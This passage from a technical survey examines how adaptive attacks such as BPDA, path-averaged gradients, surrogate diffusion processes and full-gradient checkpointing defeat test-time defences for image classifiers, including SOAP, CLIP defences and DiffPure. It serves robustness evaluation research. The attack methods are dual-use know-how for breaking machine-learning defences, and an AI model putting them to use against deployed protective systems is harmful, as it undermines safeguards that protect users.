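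This restricts the search to images that the purifier does not change, and a suitable image must also lie within the perturbation limit. Real loops also satisfy the equation only approximately. Defense-GAN, a 2018 purifier of this kind for handwritten digits, had 55 per cent accuracy under the attacks by Athalye and colleagues, although they reported zero accuracy for its underlying principle. They attribute the difference to imperfections in the working defence that make the theoretically optimal attack fail.

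### Averaging gradients along the path

The identity stand-in uses the classifier's gradient at the final purified image and ignores the steps that produced that image. Croce and colleagues used the intermediate images when they attacked SOAP, a purifier that Shi, Holtz and Mishne proposed in 2020.

SOAP relies on a second task that needs no labels. In the version under test, the purifier makes two altered copies of the image, *a*₁(*x*) and *a*₂(*x*), and changes *x* to minimise ‖*f*(*a*₁(*x*)) − *f*(*a*₂(*x*))‖₂, so that the classifier treats both copies alike. It takes five PGD steps, repeats this for eleven limits on how much it may change *x*, and keeps the result with the lowest loss. One classification therefore takes 110 forward and backward passes, followed by a final forward pass. The sign function in the PGD steps and the choice among eleven results both interfere with the exact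 gradient.

The original paper reported 51.02 per cent robust accuracy on images made with a single fast gradient sign step on the undefended network. That single step often lowered accuracy more than PGD did, which is suspicious because PGD should be the stronger attack.

If the purifier produces the images *z*₁, …, *z*_T, path averaging replaces the gradient with

$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z = z_t}$$

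Croce and colleagues ran 1,000 iterations of APGD along this direction and reduced SOAP's robust accuracy to 3.7 per cent, while its clean accuracy was 83.7 per cent. Their intuition is that the attack pushes every image along the path towards a wrong label. The average may also be steadier than the gradient at the final image, which can change abruptly when the loop settles on a different image.

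The attacker no longer optimises the right objective. The classifier labels only the final image, so an attack can raise the loss at every earlier image and still fail. Croce and colleagues give no figure for SOAP under the plain identity, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from averaging and how much from including the defence in the attack.

### Attacking a shorter loop

An evaluator can also search for adversarial images using a copy of the defence with fewer inner steps, as Croce and colleagues did with Hedge Defense. Its inventors had reported gains of two to four points, mainly against images computed on the undefended classifier. They had also tried an attack equivalent to BPDA, but without averaging over the random starting point.

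Croce and colleagues wrote the defence from its published description because there was no official code. Their attack ran five of the 20 inner steps, used the identity in the backward pass, and averaged gradients over four random starting points. They ran APGD five times per image for 50 iterations, each time targeting a different wrong class, which takes 1,000 gradients per image. With five inner steps, each gradient needs six forward and six backward passes, instead of 21 of each for the full defence.

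They tested three adversarially trained networks. The columns for the defended network give its accuracy with all 20 steps.

| Network | Undefended | Defended, images from the undefended network | Defended, images from the 5-step copy | Defended, worse of the two for each image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.1% | 61.0% |
| Middle | 59.2% | 65.5% | 59.6% | 59.2% |
| Weakest | 45.0% | 54.1% | 45.8% | 45.2% |

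Hedge Defense seems to add between three and nine points against images from the undefended network. Against the combined attack, it lowers the strongest network's score by two points and barely changes the others' scores.

This attack replaces the defence with a five-step copy in both the forward and backward passes of the search. Athalye and colleagues had found that replacing a defence in both passes works badly. The step size probably explains why it succeeded here. Each step moves a colour value by 4/255, and the defence may move it by at most 8/255 in either direction. A value whose gradient keeps the same sign therefore reaches its limit within four steps, wherever it started, so the five-step copy makes much of the same change as the full loop.

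A short copy is less reliable when the loop's behaviour changes as it runs. In the overcorrecting purifier, the derivative is +0.39 after five steps and −0.32 after twenty, so an attack on the five-step copy would move the input in the wrong direction.

### Transferring images and searching without gradients

The attack that needs the least compute transfers adversarial images from the undefended classifier. It doesn't require the derivative of the loop, but it also isn't adapted to what the loop does, so a weak defence can withstand it.

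AID-purifier, which Hwang, Lee and Rhee proposed in 2021, shows the risk of testing a defence only on transferred images. It changes an image by gradient steps until a discriminator rates it as less likely to be adversarial. On CIFAR-10, the undefended classifier had a robust accuracy of 49.3 per cent, and the purified one scored 56.0 per cent on transferred images. When Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence with APGD and BPDA, the figure fell to 43.8 per cent. A transfer test alone would have shown a gain of almost seven points for a defence that lowers robust accuracy by more than five. On CIFAR-100, the undefended classifier scored 23.3 per cent, and the purified one scored 32.3 per cent on transferred images and 18.2 per cent under the direct attack.

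Transfer can still be the strongest attack available, provided that the evaluator transfers the right images. SODEF, a 2021 defence by Kang and colleagues, takes a robust network and adds a layer in which the signal evolves under a differential equation towards a stable point, so that small disturbances should die out. They tested it partly by transferring images from AutoAttack. But by default, AutoAttack returns the original image if the attack fails or the network already misclassifies it. Since the underlying network was robust, most of the images in the transfer test were unmodified.

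Croce and colleagues instead used APGD to maximise the loss on every image and kept the results whether or not they fooled the underlying network. SODEF's robust accuracy was 60.9 per cent on the AutoAttack images and 52.2 per cent on theirs, compared with 53.9 per cent for the underlying network alone. The same default raised Hedge Defense's measured robust accuracy from 65.9 to 69.2 per cent on the strongest network.

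Evaluators can also attack without gradients. Neither the score-based Square Attack nor the label-only RayS requires the loop to be differentiable. Both need many queries instead, and random draws in the defence make the results noisy. Evaluators chose RayS for only one of the nine defences, Anti-Adversaries, which distorts the scores but leaves the labels unchanged. Such a search takes a very long time against a slow defence. SOAP takes 518 times as long as its underlying classifier, so 10,000 queries to it take as long as about five million ordinary classifications.

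### The nine defences compared

The table lists each defence's published robust accuracy, the re-measured figure and the robust accuracy of the underlying static model. The perturbation limit is 8/255, except for closed-loop control, where it is 2/255. The "reported" figure for closed-loop control is the 34.5 per cent that Croce and colleagues obtained when they reproduced the original test. They tested the purifier by Mao and colleagues with batches of 50 images instead of 512.

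| Defence | Attack used | Reported | Re-measured | Static model | Classification time, relative to static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | Transfer with APGD | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control | APGD, BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| Hedge Defense | Transfer from a 5-step copy, with APGD, BPDA and EOT | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-Adversaries | RayS | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
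| SOAP | APGD, path-averaged BPDA | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| ATLD+ | APGD, exact gradient | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
| AID-purifier | APGD, BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Purifier by Mao and colleagues | APGD, BPDA, EOT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | APGD, EOT, exact gradient | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four of the nine defences lost more than half of their reported robust accuracy. Five of the nine were built on an adversarially trained network, and none of these improved on it. Four of the five scored lower than the network alone, but only AID-purifier by more than two points. Many of the figures come from 1,000 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 points for an accuracy near 55 per cent. The error in the difference should be smaller when both versions classify the same images. Even so, a deficit of one or two points is weak evidence that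 a defence does harm, though it is good evidence against the gains its inventors reported.

Some defences still improved robustness, mostly where the underlying network had little or none. Closed-loop control, SOAP and ATLD+ kept gains of about four to six points. ADP kept a substantial gain of 33.7 points in front of a classifier with no robustness of its own, but this is less than the 44.04 per cent that Croce and Hein measured for an adversarially trained network from 2018.

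AID-purifier also raised robust accuracy on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, from 10.5 to 29.1 per cent at a limit of 12/255. A longer attack with more restarts reduced this to 25.0 per cent. But the static network was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues note that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40 per cent on the same data. Stronger attacks could further reduce all of these remaining gains.

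Despite their results, Croce and colleagues still call test-time defence a promising approach. They suggest that the defender's additional computation could become an advantage if it forces an even larger increase on the attacker. Their own work offers some support for this, since the attack on ADP needed 2,000 gradients for each image. But the defender must do the extra computation for every input, while an attacker may need only one success. They also ask researchers to report gains in robustness together with the computation required, and by that measure most of the nine defences compare badly with a static network.

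### How newer defences test themselves

#### A low-entropy defence built on SOAP

Some later papers use these attacks on their own defences. In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) observe that networks often misclassify adversarial images with high confidence, and therefore low entropy. Their method, REAL, adds two stages to an existing purifier such as SOAP. The first changes the image to raise the prediction's entropy, which should weaken the adversarial change, and the second lowers the entropy again to obtain a confident label. REAL repeats both stages for up to five rounds.

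On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the lowest accuracy of SOAP with REAL across seven standard attacks was 58.29 per cent, compared with 51.02 per cent for SOAP alone. The single fast gradient sign step did the most damage. SOAP with REAL kept 62.43 per cent accuracy under PGD and 70.48 per cent under AutoAttack, even though AutoAttack contains two improved versions of PGD. The original tests of SOAP showed the same suspicious ordering.

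Ma and colleagues then ran the path-averaged attack with 1,000 iterations.

| Network | No defence | SOAP | SOAP with REAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 4.00% | 3.60% | 18.70% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 17.20% | 11.30% | 20.50% |

REAL kept a gain of almost 15 points over the undefended ResNet-18, but only about three over the undefended WideResNet. The undefended figures are odd, because ordinary PGD reduced the accuracy of both network types to zero elsewhere in the paper. Either the attack ran below full strength, or those rows measure something different, such as accuracy on images computed for the defended network.

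This attack may also be poorly suited to REAL. It averages gradients along the whole path, which now includes images that the defence has deliberately made ambiguous. An attack that averaged only over the second stage might do better. Ma and colleagues attribute the remaining accuracy partly to their method making the gradient direction harder to identify, which would hinder gradient attacks but would not show that adversarial images are absent.

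They also combined REAL with ADP and report at least 92.29 per cent accuracy on a WideResNet across the standard attacks, almost the same as its clean accuracy of 92.57 per cent. In that test ADP alone scored 72.99 per cent, more than twice what Croce and colleagues had measured with the real gradient. The path-averaged attack was used only on REAL with SOAP, so no comparable adaptive test supports the figure for REAL with ADP.

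#### Test-time defences for CLIP

Much of the recent work protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its content, and assigns the image to the class whose description has the most similar embedding, so it can classify images without training on the particular classes. Adversarial training takes a lot of compute for a model of this size and can damage this ability, so a defence that leaves the model unchanged is attractive.

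*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025), by Xing, Zhao and Sebe, introduced test-time counterattacks (TTC), which use a few PGD steps to push the image's embedding away from where the attacker left it. The paper names Hedge Defense as its closest relative and acknowledges that adaptive attacks have bypassed earlier test-time defences.

Su and Balogh (2025) proposed ATAC, a defence with no inner optimisation. ATAC makes five altered copies of an image, one flipped and four rotated, and measures how each alteration shifts the embedding. It then computes τ, the mean cosine similarity between each shift and the average shift. If τ exceeds 0.85, the shifts point in similar directions, so ATAC treats the image as adversarial and corrects the embedding along the average shift.

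ATAC averaged 80.94 per cent accuracy over 13 datasets against ten steps of PGD on undefended CLIP, with a perturbation limit of 4/255. TTC averaged 19.74 per cent, and the best earlier method, which adjusts the text prompts for each image, averaged 33.05 per cent. ATAC was less accurate on clean images (60.20 per cent) than on attacked ones.

Su and Balogh traced this oddity to the attack. PGD uses the correct label to push the embedding away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. ATAC estimates the direction and reverses it. ATAC's average on six of the datasets fell from about 81 to 54.13 per cent when they stopped PGD as soon as the predicted label changed, and to 35.44 per cent when they aimed PGD at a particular wrong class instead.

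They also tried PGD with a perturbation limit of 127.5/255, and ATAC's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 98.25 per cent. At that limit, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no deterministic classifier can exceed about 10 per cent accuracy against the strongest attack on ten equally common classes. The high figure measures how easily ATAC can undo this particular attack.

The adaptive attacks on ATAC include the whole defence. The on-off decision at τ = 0.85 has no useful derivative, so Su and Balogh replaced it with a steep sigmoid, σ(40(τ − 0.85)), which is close to zero below the threshold and close to one above it. Their "Lure" attack raises τ to trigger the correction and maximises the loss after correction. Their "Avoid" attack lowers τ to prevent the correction and maximises the loss of undefended CLIP. The averages below cover six datasets.

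| Defence | PGD on undefended CLIP | Avoid | Lure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 76.67% | 24.25% | 7.21% |
| TTC | 16.46% | 2.78% | 1.28% |

Su and Balogh describe the remaining 7.21 per cent as nontrivial robustness, and point out that attacking ATAC took over four times as long per image as attacking TTC. But attacking ATAC still took only about 0.65 seconds per image, and the attack ran for just ten steps. A longer attack would probably lower the robustness further.

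Their figures for TTC are the closest thing to an independent adaptive test of a CLIP defence, although they come from the inventors of a competing method. The Lure attack on TTC follows an idea from TTC's own paper. TTC's counterattack was limited to 4/255 in the ordinary test and 2/255 in the adaptive one, so the figures may not describe exactly the same defence.

Other papers on CLIP use weaker tests. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) computes its adversarial images on undefended CLIP, on the assumption that attackers have the public model but do not know about the defence. Such an attacker is plausible, but the result then depends on the defence staying secret. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) reports that TTC provides limited robustness against 100 steps of PGD, and proposes a stronger counterattack to replace it.

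In *ReACT-CLIP*, Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026) also generate the attack before applying their defence, which adjusts the strength of its correction for each image. They report a robust accuracy of about 60 per cent at every perturbation limit from 1/255 to 16/255. According to Athalye and colleagues, accuracy that does not fall as the limit grows is one sign of a failing attack. Here it probably does not fall because the attack is generated without the correction. There seems to be no independent study of CLIP defences as large as the nine-defence study yet.

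## Attacking purification by diffusion and energy models

Most of the purifiers described so far take at most a few dozen steps. DiffPure (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) takes about a hundred, each requiring a pass through a large neural network. A 2021 purifier by Hill, Mitchell and Zhu, based on an energy model, takes 1,500. Both also add fresh noise at every step. Ordinary backpropagation through such a loop runs out of memory, so early evaluations used approximate gradients. This made both defences look far more robust than they are.

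### How the two purifiers clean an image

Before its diffusion model removes any noise, DiffPure adds a large amount of random noise to the attacker's image *x*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

On CIFAR-10, the defence adds noise up to step 100 of a 1,000-step schedule. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a schedule in which ᾱ is about 0.90 at that step. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these models, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43/255 on the ordinary scale, more than five times the attacker's limit of 8/255. The noise should mask the attacker's change but leave the object recognisable.

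A network ε_θ then estimates the noise in the current image, and each step removes a little of it:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

The schedule fixes α_t and σ_t, ᾱ_t is the product of the α values up to step *t*, and *z*_t is fresh noise. This is the discrete version, known as DDPM. DiffPure uses a continuous version, usually called score-based, which solves a stochastic differential equation numerically in small steps.

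An energy model is a network *U* that gives each image a single number, which is low for natural-looking images. The purifier lowers it with Langevin steps:

$$x^{(k+1)} = x^{(k)} - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\nabla U\big(x^{(k)}\big) + \eta z_k$$

Without the noise *z*_k, this would be gradient descent on *U*, so the energy purifier is a noisy optimisation with *U* as its inner objective. DiffPure is also a long chain of differentiable updates, so the attacker faces the same gradient problem even though DiffPure does not minimise a fixed objective.

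The attacker's image enters both loops only at the start, so truncated backpropagation gives a gradient of zero unless the evaluator treats the purifier's correction to the image as the loop's state. With that change, each step kept in the energy model's loop multiplies the classifier's gradient by a matrix *I* − (η²/2)∇²*U*. Keeping no steps (*K* = 0) gives BPDA with the identity, and keeping all of them (*K* = *T*) gives the full gradient. The published evaluations compare these two gradients and several approximations to the full gradient.

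### The adjoint method and the surrogate process

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with the adjoint method. Suppose the denoising follows a continuous path *x*(*s*) whose non-random part has slope *f*, and let *a*(*s*) be the sensitivity of the classifier's loss to *x*(*s*). Then

$$\frac{da}{ds} = -\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} a$$

The noise drops out of this equation because its size does not depend on *x*. The solver runs backwards from the purified image, rebuilding the path instead of storing it. In theory this gives the exact gradient, but Lee and Kim point out that in practice the gradient's accuracy depends on the solver's. Because the solver takes finite steps, the rebuilt path can drift from the one the image actually followed, and the sensitivity is then computed from derivatives at the wrong images.

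With this gradient, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64 per cent for DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and 71.29 per cent with the larger WideResNet-70-16.

Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise as the original diffusion process, but in fewer, larger steps so that it fits in memory. The attacker backpropagates through the whole surrogate and uses the result as the gradient of the original process. Lee and Kim ran 200 steps of PGD on DiffPure, with 20 random draws per gradient. They also attacked GDMP, a guided variant that pulls each denoising step towards the input image, and two defences without diffusion, where they could backpropagate through the whole defence.

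| Defence | Earlier gradient | Robust accuracy | Direct backpropagation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | Adjoint | 74.38% | Through the surrogate | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | Through the surrogate | 24.06% |
| SODEF | Adjoint | 57.76% | Through the full defence | 49.28% |
| DISCO | BPDA | 47.18% | Through the full defence | 0.00% |

GDMP probably does worst among the diffusion purifiers because its guidance also restores the attacker's change. SODEF's robust accuracy of 49.28 per cent is lower than both the 53.69 per cent of its underlying network and the 52.2 per cent that Croce and colleagues had reached with transferred images.

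### DiffAttack and its extra loss

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) backpropagated through the long purification loop itself. Their segment-wise algorithm is a form of checkpointing that stores the image after every step. Its memory use stayed almost constant up to 1,000 steps, whereas ordinary backpropagation could not reach 30.

They also changed the attacker's objective. The classifier's gradient has to pass through thousands of network layers and may vanish on the way, so they added a loss at intermediate steps. Let *x*_t be the image at noise level *t* while the purifier is adding noise, and *x′*_t the image at the same level while it is removing noise. The attack maximises

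$$L_{\text{classifier}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[w(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big]$$

where *d* is a distance, *w*(*t*) weights the noise levels and λ sets the balance. Raising the second term makes the denoiser reconstruct the image badly, and part of its gradient reaches the attacker's image by a much shorter route. However, a bad reconstruction may still get the right label, so a large λ can distract the attack from the classifier.

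DiffAttack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy from 70.64 to 46.88 per cent with the smaller classifier. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier and a perturbation limit of 4/255, accuracy fell from 40.93 to 28.13 per cent. Kang and colleagues credit both the change in gradient and the extra loss, but their comparison with the adjoint attack changes the two together. Lee and Kim had already reduced accuracy to 46.84 per cent with the same type of classifier and no extra loss, which suggests that the loss contributed little.

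### Faults in the backward pass

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, examined the earlier programs that used checkpointing on diffusion purifiers and found problems in all of them. They describe five, none of which stops a program from running and returning a plausible gradient:

- Attacks averaged too few random draws, partly because standard software purified the copies one after another. Running them in parallel made up to 128 draws practical.
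- A widely used solver library rounds the time values it receives. If the checkpointing code overlooks this, it calls the denoiser at slightly different times in the two passes.
- Some programs did not reuse the same random draws when they recomputed a step. This has little effect on plain DiffPure, where the noise is simply added, but it can bias the gradient of a guided purifier.
- Basic checkpointing missed the path from the attacker's image to the loss through the guidance. The guidance is often itself a gradient, so the software also drops the second derivatives by default.
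- The code for DiffHammer, a 2024 attack, contained a faulty version of Lee and Kim's surrogate.

MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, shows how much omitting the guidance gradient can matter. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the attacker's image only as guidance, so an attack that omits this gradient gets no gradient with respect to the input. Its inventors reported 92.67 per cent robust accuracy with a WideResNet-28-10. Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradient and measured 25.78 per cent, even though they let the defence take a majority vote over 128 purifications.

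They also re-ran DiffAttack and DiffHammer with corrected gradients. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had argued in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random draws can leave the attack without a useful direction, and had concentrated on the purifications easiest to attack. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the larger classifier when the defence takes a majority vote over ten purifications.

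| Attack | DiffPure | GDMP |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 72.27% | 53.52% |
| AutoAttack with the full gradient | 39.45% | 16.80% |
| DiffAttack with the corrected gradient | 39.45% | 14.45% |
| DiffHammer with the corrected gradient | 38.28% | 25.39% |

With 256 test images, the standard error is two to three percentage points, so among the three corrected attacks only DiffHammer's weaker result on GDMP differs clearly from the others. On ImageNet, with a DeiT-S transformer as the classifier, DiffAttack's extra loss made the attack weaker, leaving 42.21 per cent accuracy compared with 32.81 per cent for the plain full gradient. Once the gradient is correct, the special techniques do not seem to strengthen the attack reliably.

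Kassis and colleagues offer a theorem to explain this. It describes the attack as optimising the denoiser's parameters to produce adversarial images. The denoiser's weights never change, so the theorem amounts to the claim that the denoiser is also a neural network and the attacker's image can fool it. That is enough to undermine the defenders' assumption that a diffusion model always returns a natural image, and that an attacker could at best evade it.

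### The full gradient through 100 and 1,500 steps

*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, May 2026) used the full gradient to attack diffusion and energy purifiers under the same conditions. Hill had co-invented the energy purifier. MEFA uses checkpointing and keeps the image and the noise from every step in ordinary computer memory. For 1,500 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, these take about 37 megabytes. Without checkpointing, a 16-gigabyte graphics card could not fit more than 150 steps of the loop. MEFA takes about twice as long per gradient.

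They used the same 510 CIFAR-10 images, WideResNet-28-10 classifier and perturbation limit of 8/255 throughout. PGD ran for 100 steps of size 2/255, with 20 random draws per gradient. They saved the final adversarial images and scored them separately, purifying each 50 times and averaging the classifier's outputs.

| Purifier | Steps | Clean images | BPDA | Full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-based diffusion (DiffPure) | 100 | 93.33% | 86.08% | 41.76% |
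| Discrete diffusion (DDPM) | 100 | 90.79% | 76.47% | 35.48% |
| Energy model with smooth activations | 1,500 | 84.51% | 49.80% | 6.08% |

Both attacks use PGD with the same number of draws, so the difference comes from the gradient. The identity approximates a diffusion purifier poorly, because the purifier covers much of the attacker's change with noise and rebuilds the image from what is left. When Du and colleagues used APGD instead of PGD, the full-gradient attack left DiffPure with 42.75 per cent, almost the same result. Lee and Kim had recommended PGD over AutoAttack, which left 63.60 per cent in their tests. Since AutoAttack is built around APGD, its weaker result probably came from how it handled the randomness or the gradient rather than from APGD's search.

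The figure of 6.08 per cent comes from an energy model that Du and colleagues retrained before attacking it. The original network uses leaky ReLU activations, which make *U* piecewise linear. Its second derivatives are therefore zero almost everywhere, so each matrix *I* − (η²/2)∇²*U* is the identity and the exact gradient is the same as BPDA's. Sign steps have the same effect. The full gradient could improve on BPDA only after Du and colleagues replaced the activations with a smooth version whose second derivatives are not zero.

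The original model may be just as weak as the smooth version. With the same step-size rule, BPDA left similar accuracy on both, 53.50 per cent on the original and 55.10 per cent on the smooth version. Attacking the original with the smooth network's gradients would test this directly.

Computing the full gradient is slow. On workstations with three small graphics cards, one experiment took four and a half days for the energy model and nine days for DiffPure. Against DiffPure, MEFA took 18 minutes per image, the adjoint method 23 and the surrogate about four. The surrogate left 50.59 per cent accuracy on the same 510 images, nine percentage points more than MEFA did, although its shortened denoising also lowered clean accuracy to 87.06 per cent. The surrogate is therefore reasonable for checking quickly whether a defence is weak, but not a good basis for the defence's final score.

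### What a score means when the defence is random

A defence with a random purifier may classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Each adversarial image therefore has a probability *p* of receiving the correct label, and the scoring rule determines how *p* affects robust accuracy. The following table shows a simple calculation that treats the runs as independent.

| Chance that the image counts as robust | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.7 | *p* = 0.3 |
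|---|---|---|---|
| One run, correct | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| Majority of 50 runs correct | Almost 100% | Over 99% | Under 1% |
| All of 10 runs correct | 35% | 3% | Almost 0% |

One run per image estimates how often a single submission gets the right label. A majority vote or an average over many runs estimates the defence's usual output. The vote or average also evaluates a different defence from DiffPure as originally proposed, since an operator would have to purify every image many times to get the same results. Requiring every run to be correct is appropriate when an attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. Wang and colleagues argued that a single run understates this risk, and Kassis and colleagues note that a spam filter, for example, may allow any number of attempts. Using the same full-gradient attack, Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack as 17.19 per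 cent when one error in ten runs counted as a success for the attacker, and 39.45 per cent by majority vote.

Averaging can raise or lower a score. Du and colleagues found that going from one run to 50 raised DiffPure's accuracy under BPDA from 80.39 to 86.08 per cent, because most images keep a *p* well above one half under that attack. Under the full gradient, it lowered the accuracy of the discrete diffusion purifier from 41.56 to 35.48 per cent, because many images were already misclassified more often than not. Averaging also makes scores vary less between trials. In three trials on the same 60 images, scores ranged from 48.33 to 58.33 per cent with one run and from 55.00 to 58.33 per cent with 50.

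The scoring rule is part of a dispute over DiffAttack. Kang and colleagues reported that the attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88 per cent. Du and colleagues ran DiffAttack's code on their own 510 images, saved the results and scored them again. They measured 55.49 per cent with one run and 61.57 per cent with 50. They explain the difference by arguing that scoring during the attack can count an image as broken the first time a random run goes wrong, even if the defence usually classifies it correctly. Kassis and colleagues say the original scoring was based on a single purification of the final image. If they are right, Du and colleagues' explanation does not apply.

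Sampling error may account for part of the gap. All six figures that Kang and colleagues give for DiffAttack against score-based purification on CIFAR-10 are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that they tested 64 images. The standard error would then be about six points, so the difference between 46.88 and 55.49 per cent could easily be due to chance. The further rise to 61.57 per cent comes from averaging over 50 runs.

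Du and colleagues' comparison on their own images is more reliable. With the same 510 images, the same 50 runs and APGD as the search method, accuracy was 61.57 per cent under DiffAttack and 42.75 per cent under MEFA. They attribute the difference to DiffAttack's gradient. The DiffAttack paper gives the exact chain rule, but Du and colleagues report that its code uses the adjoint method for score-based purifiers. This agrees with Kassis and colleagues' finding that DiffAttack, once it has the correct gradient, performs about as well as the plain attack on DiffPure.

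### How much of the robustness comes from randomness

DiffPure keeps about 40 per cent accuracy even when the attacker uses the full gradient. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, attribute most of this remaining accuracy to randomness. They gave the attacker the exact noise the defence would draw and compared two versions of the purifier. One draws random noise both when adding noise and when removing it. The other removes the noise deterministically, using a sampler called DDIM.

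The DDIM version lost almost all its robustness once the attacker knew the initial noise, while the other version kept much of its robustness until the attacker also knew the noise from the denoising steps. If the noise protected the classifier by overwhelming the adversarial changes, it should have done so even when the attacker knew its values. Liu and colleagues conclude that the purifier removes adversarial changes poorly and relies on hiding the best direction of attack. An attacker can recover part of that direction by averaging gradients over several draws of the noise. In Liu and colleagues' tests, using ten draws per gradient instead of one reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 69.04 to 55.96 per cent.

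The randomness is real protection as long as it stays private, but it protects only some of the images.

The length of the loop seems to matter much less than the noise. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, attacked DiffPure with the full gradient, 200 steps of PGD and 20 draws per gradient. With the DDIM sampler, cutting the purifier from 100 denoising steps to one changed robust accuracy from 41.21 to 41.41 per cent and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. A defender can drop nearly the whole loop without losing robustness, and an evaluator can then compute the exact gradient by ordinary backpropagation. With the original sampler, which adds noise at each denoising step, a single step reduced clean accuracy to 17.58 per cent, so this shortcut depends on the sampler.

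### Training the purifier to remove attacks

An ordinary diffusion model learns to restore an image to its state before noise was added, so in an attack it is restoring the adversarial image. ADBM (adversarial diffusion bridge model) is trained to restore the clean image instead. Li and colleagues add an adversarial change to each clean training image, then add noise, and train the network to remove both. They compute the change with three steps of PGD through the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. This training takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

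The evaluation compared ADBM with DiffPure and with networks trained adversarially against changes of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. It also included two kinds of change that the training had not covered, one limited by the sum of its absolute values (ℓ1) and the other by its Euclidean length (ℓ2). The table includes the adversarially trained network with the best result in the maximum norm.

| Defence | Clean | Maximum norm, 8/255 | ℓ1, limit 12 | ℓ2, limit 1 |
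|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 93.25% | 70.72% | 8.48% | 28.98% |
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |

ADBM scores two to six points higher than DiffPure. Most of these figures have a reported spread of about two points, so the gain is plausible but small, and it was reported by ADBM's own inventors. Both purifiers score more than 20 points below an adversarially trained network on the kind of attack it was trained on. They score far above it on other kinds, which is the best remaining argument for diffusion purifiers.

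Li and colleagues also tried attacks that only query the model, and attacks that transfer adversarial images made against the undefended classifier. On the SVHN house numbers, these barely reduced the accuracy of either purifier, and RayS with 5,000 search steps left DiffPure at 92.97 per cent. Li and colleagues present this as a practical advantage, and it may be one against an attacker with few queries and no access to the model. But GDMP and the energy model also looked robust until evaluators used better gradients, so a failed query attack on a randomised defence is weak evidence of robustness.

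Kassis and colleagues designed an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily hide. They limited the changes by LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look to people, instead of setting a fixed limit on each pixel. DiffPure kept at most 3.13 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 purifications. This figure is not comparable with those for attacks limited to 8/255 per pixel, because the LPIPS limit can allow larger changes to individual pixels. Adding DiffPure to an adversarially trained classifier did not help either, leaving accuracy at 0.78 per cent.

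## Attacking models that adapt to the inputs they receive

Unlike purifiers, which leave the classifier unchanged, model adaptation retrains part or all of the classifier on the inputs it is about to label. This is a form of transductive learning, in which the learner is given the unlabelled test inputs before predicting their labels and only needs to do well on those inputs. The model therefore trains on the images the attacker submits as well as classifying them.

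### Three ways to use the test inputs

DENT makes the smallest change, adjusting only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers. Its measured robustness grows with the number of updates. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Wang and colleagues found that accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.4 per cent without DENT+ to 46.5 per cent after one update, 57.7 after three and 64.4 after six.

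Runtime masking and cleansing (RMC) works on one image at a time. The defender stores the training images and adversarial versions of them, about 250,000 images in total in the CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues. When a new image arrives, RMC finds the 1,024 stored images whose features in the network are most similar to those of the new image, trains the network on them with their correct labels, and then classifies the new image. It keeps the changed network for the next input.

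URejectron, which Goldwasser and colleagues proposed in 2020, trains a discriminator to distinguish the training images from the test batch, and refuses test inputs that the discriminator can easily pick out. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, with high probability, it accepts and mislabels only a small share of the attacked batch and refuses only a small share of clean inputs, even if the attacker may change the inputs without limit. The proof assumes a family of classifiers with bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For deep networks this number is so large that the guarantee is of little practical use.

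### The same batch on both levels

Chen and colleagues write the attack on such a defence as

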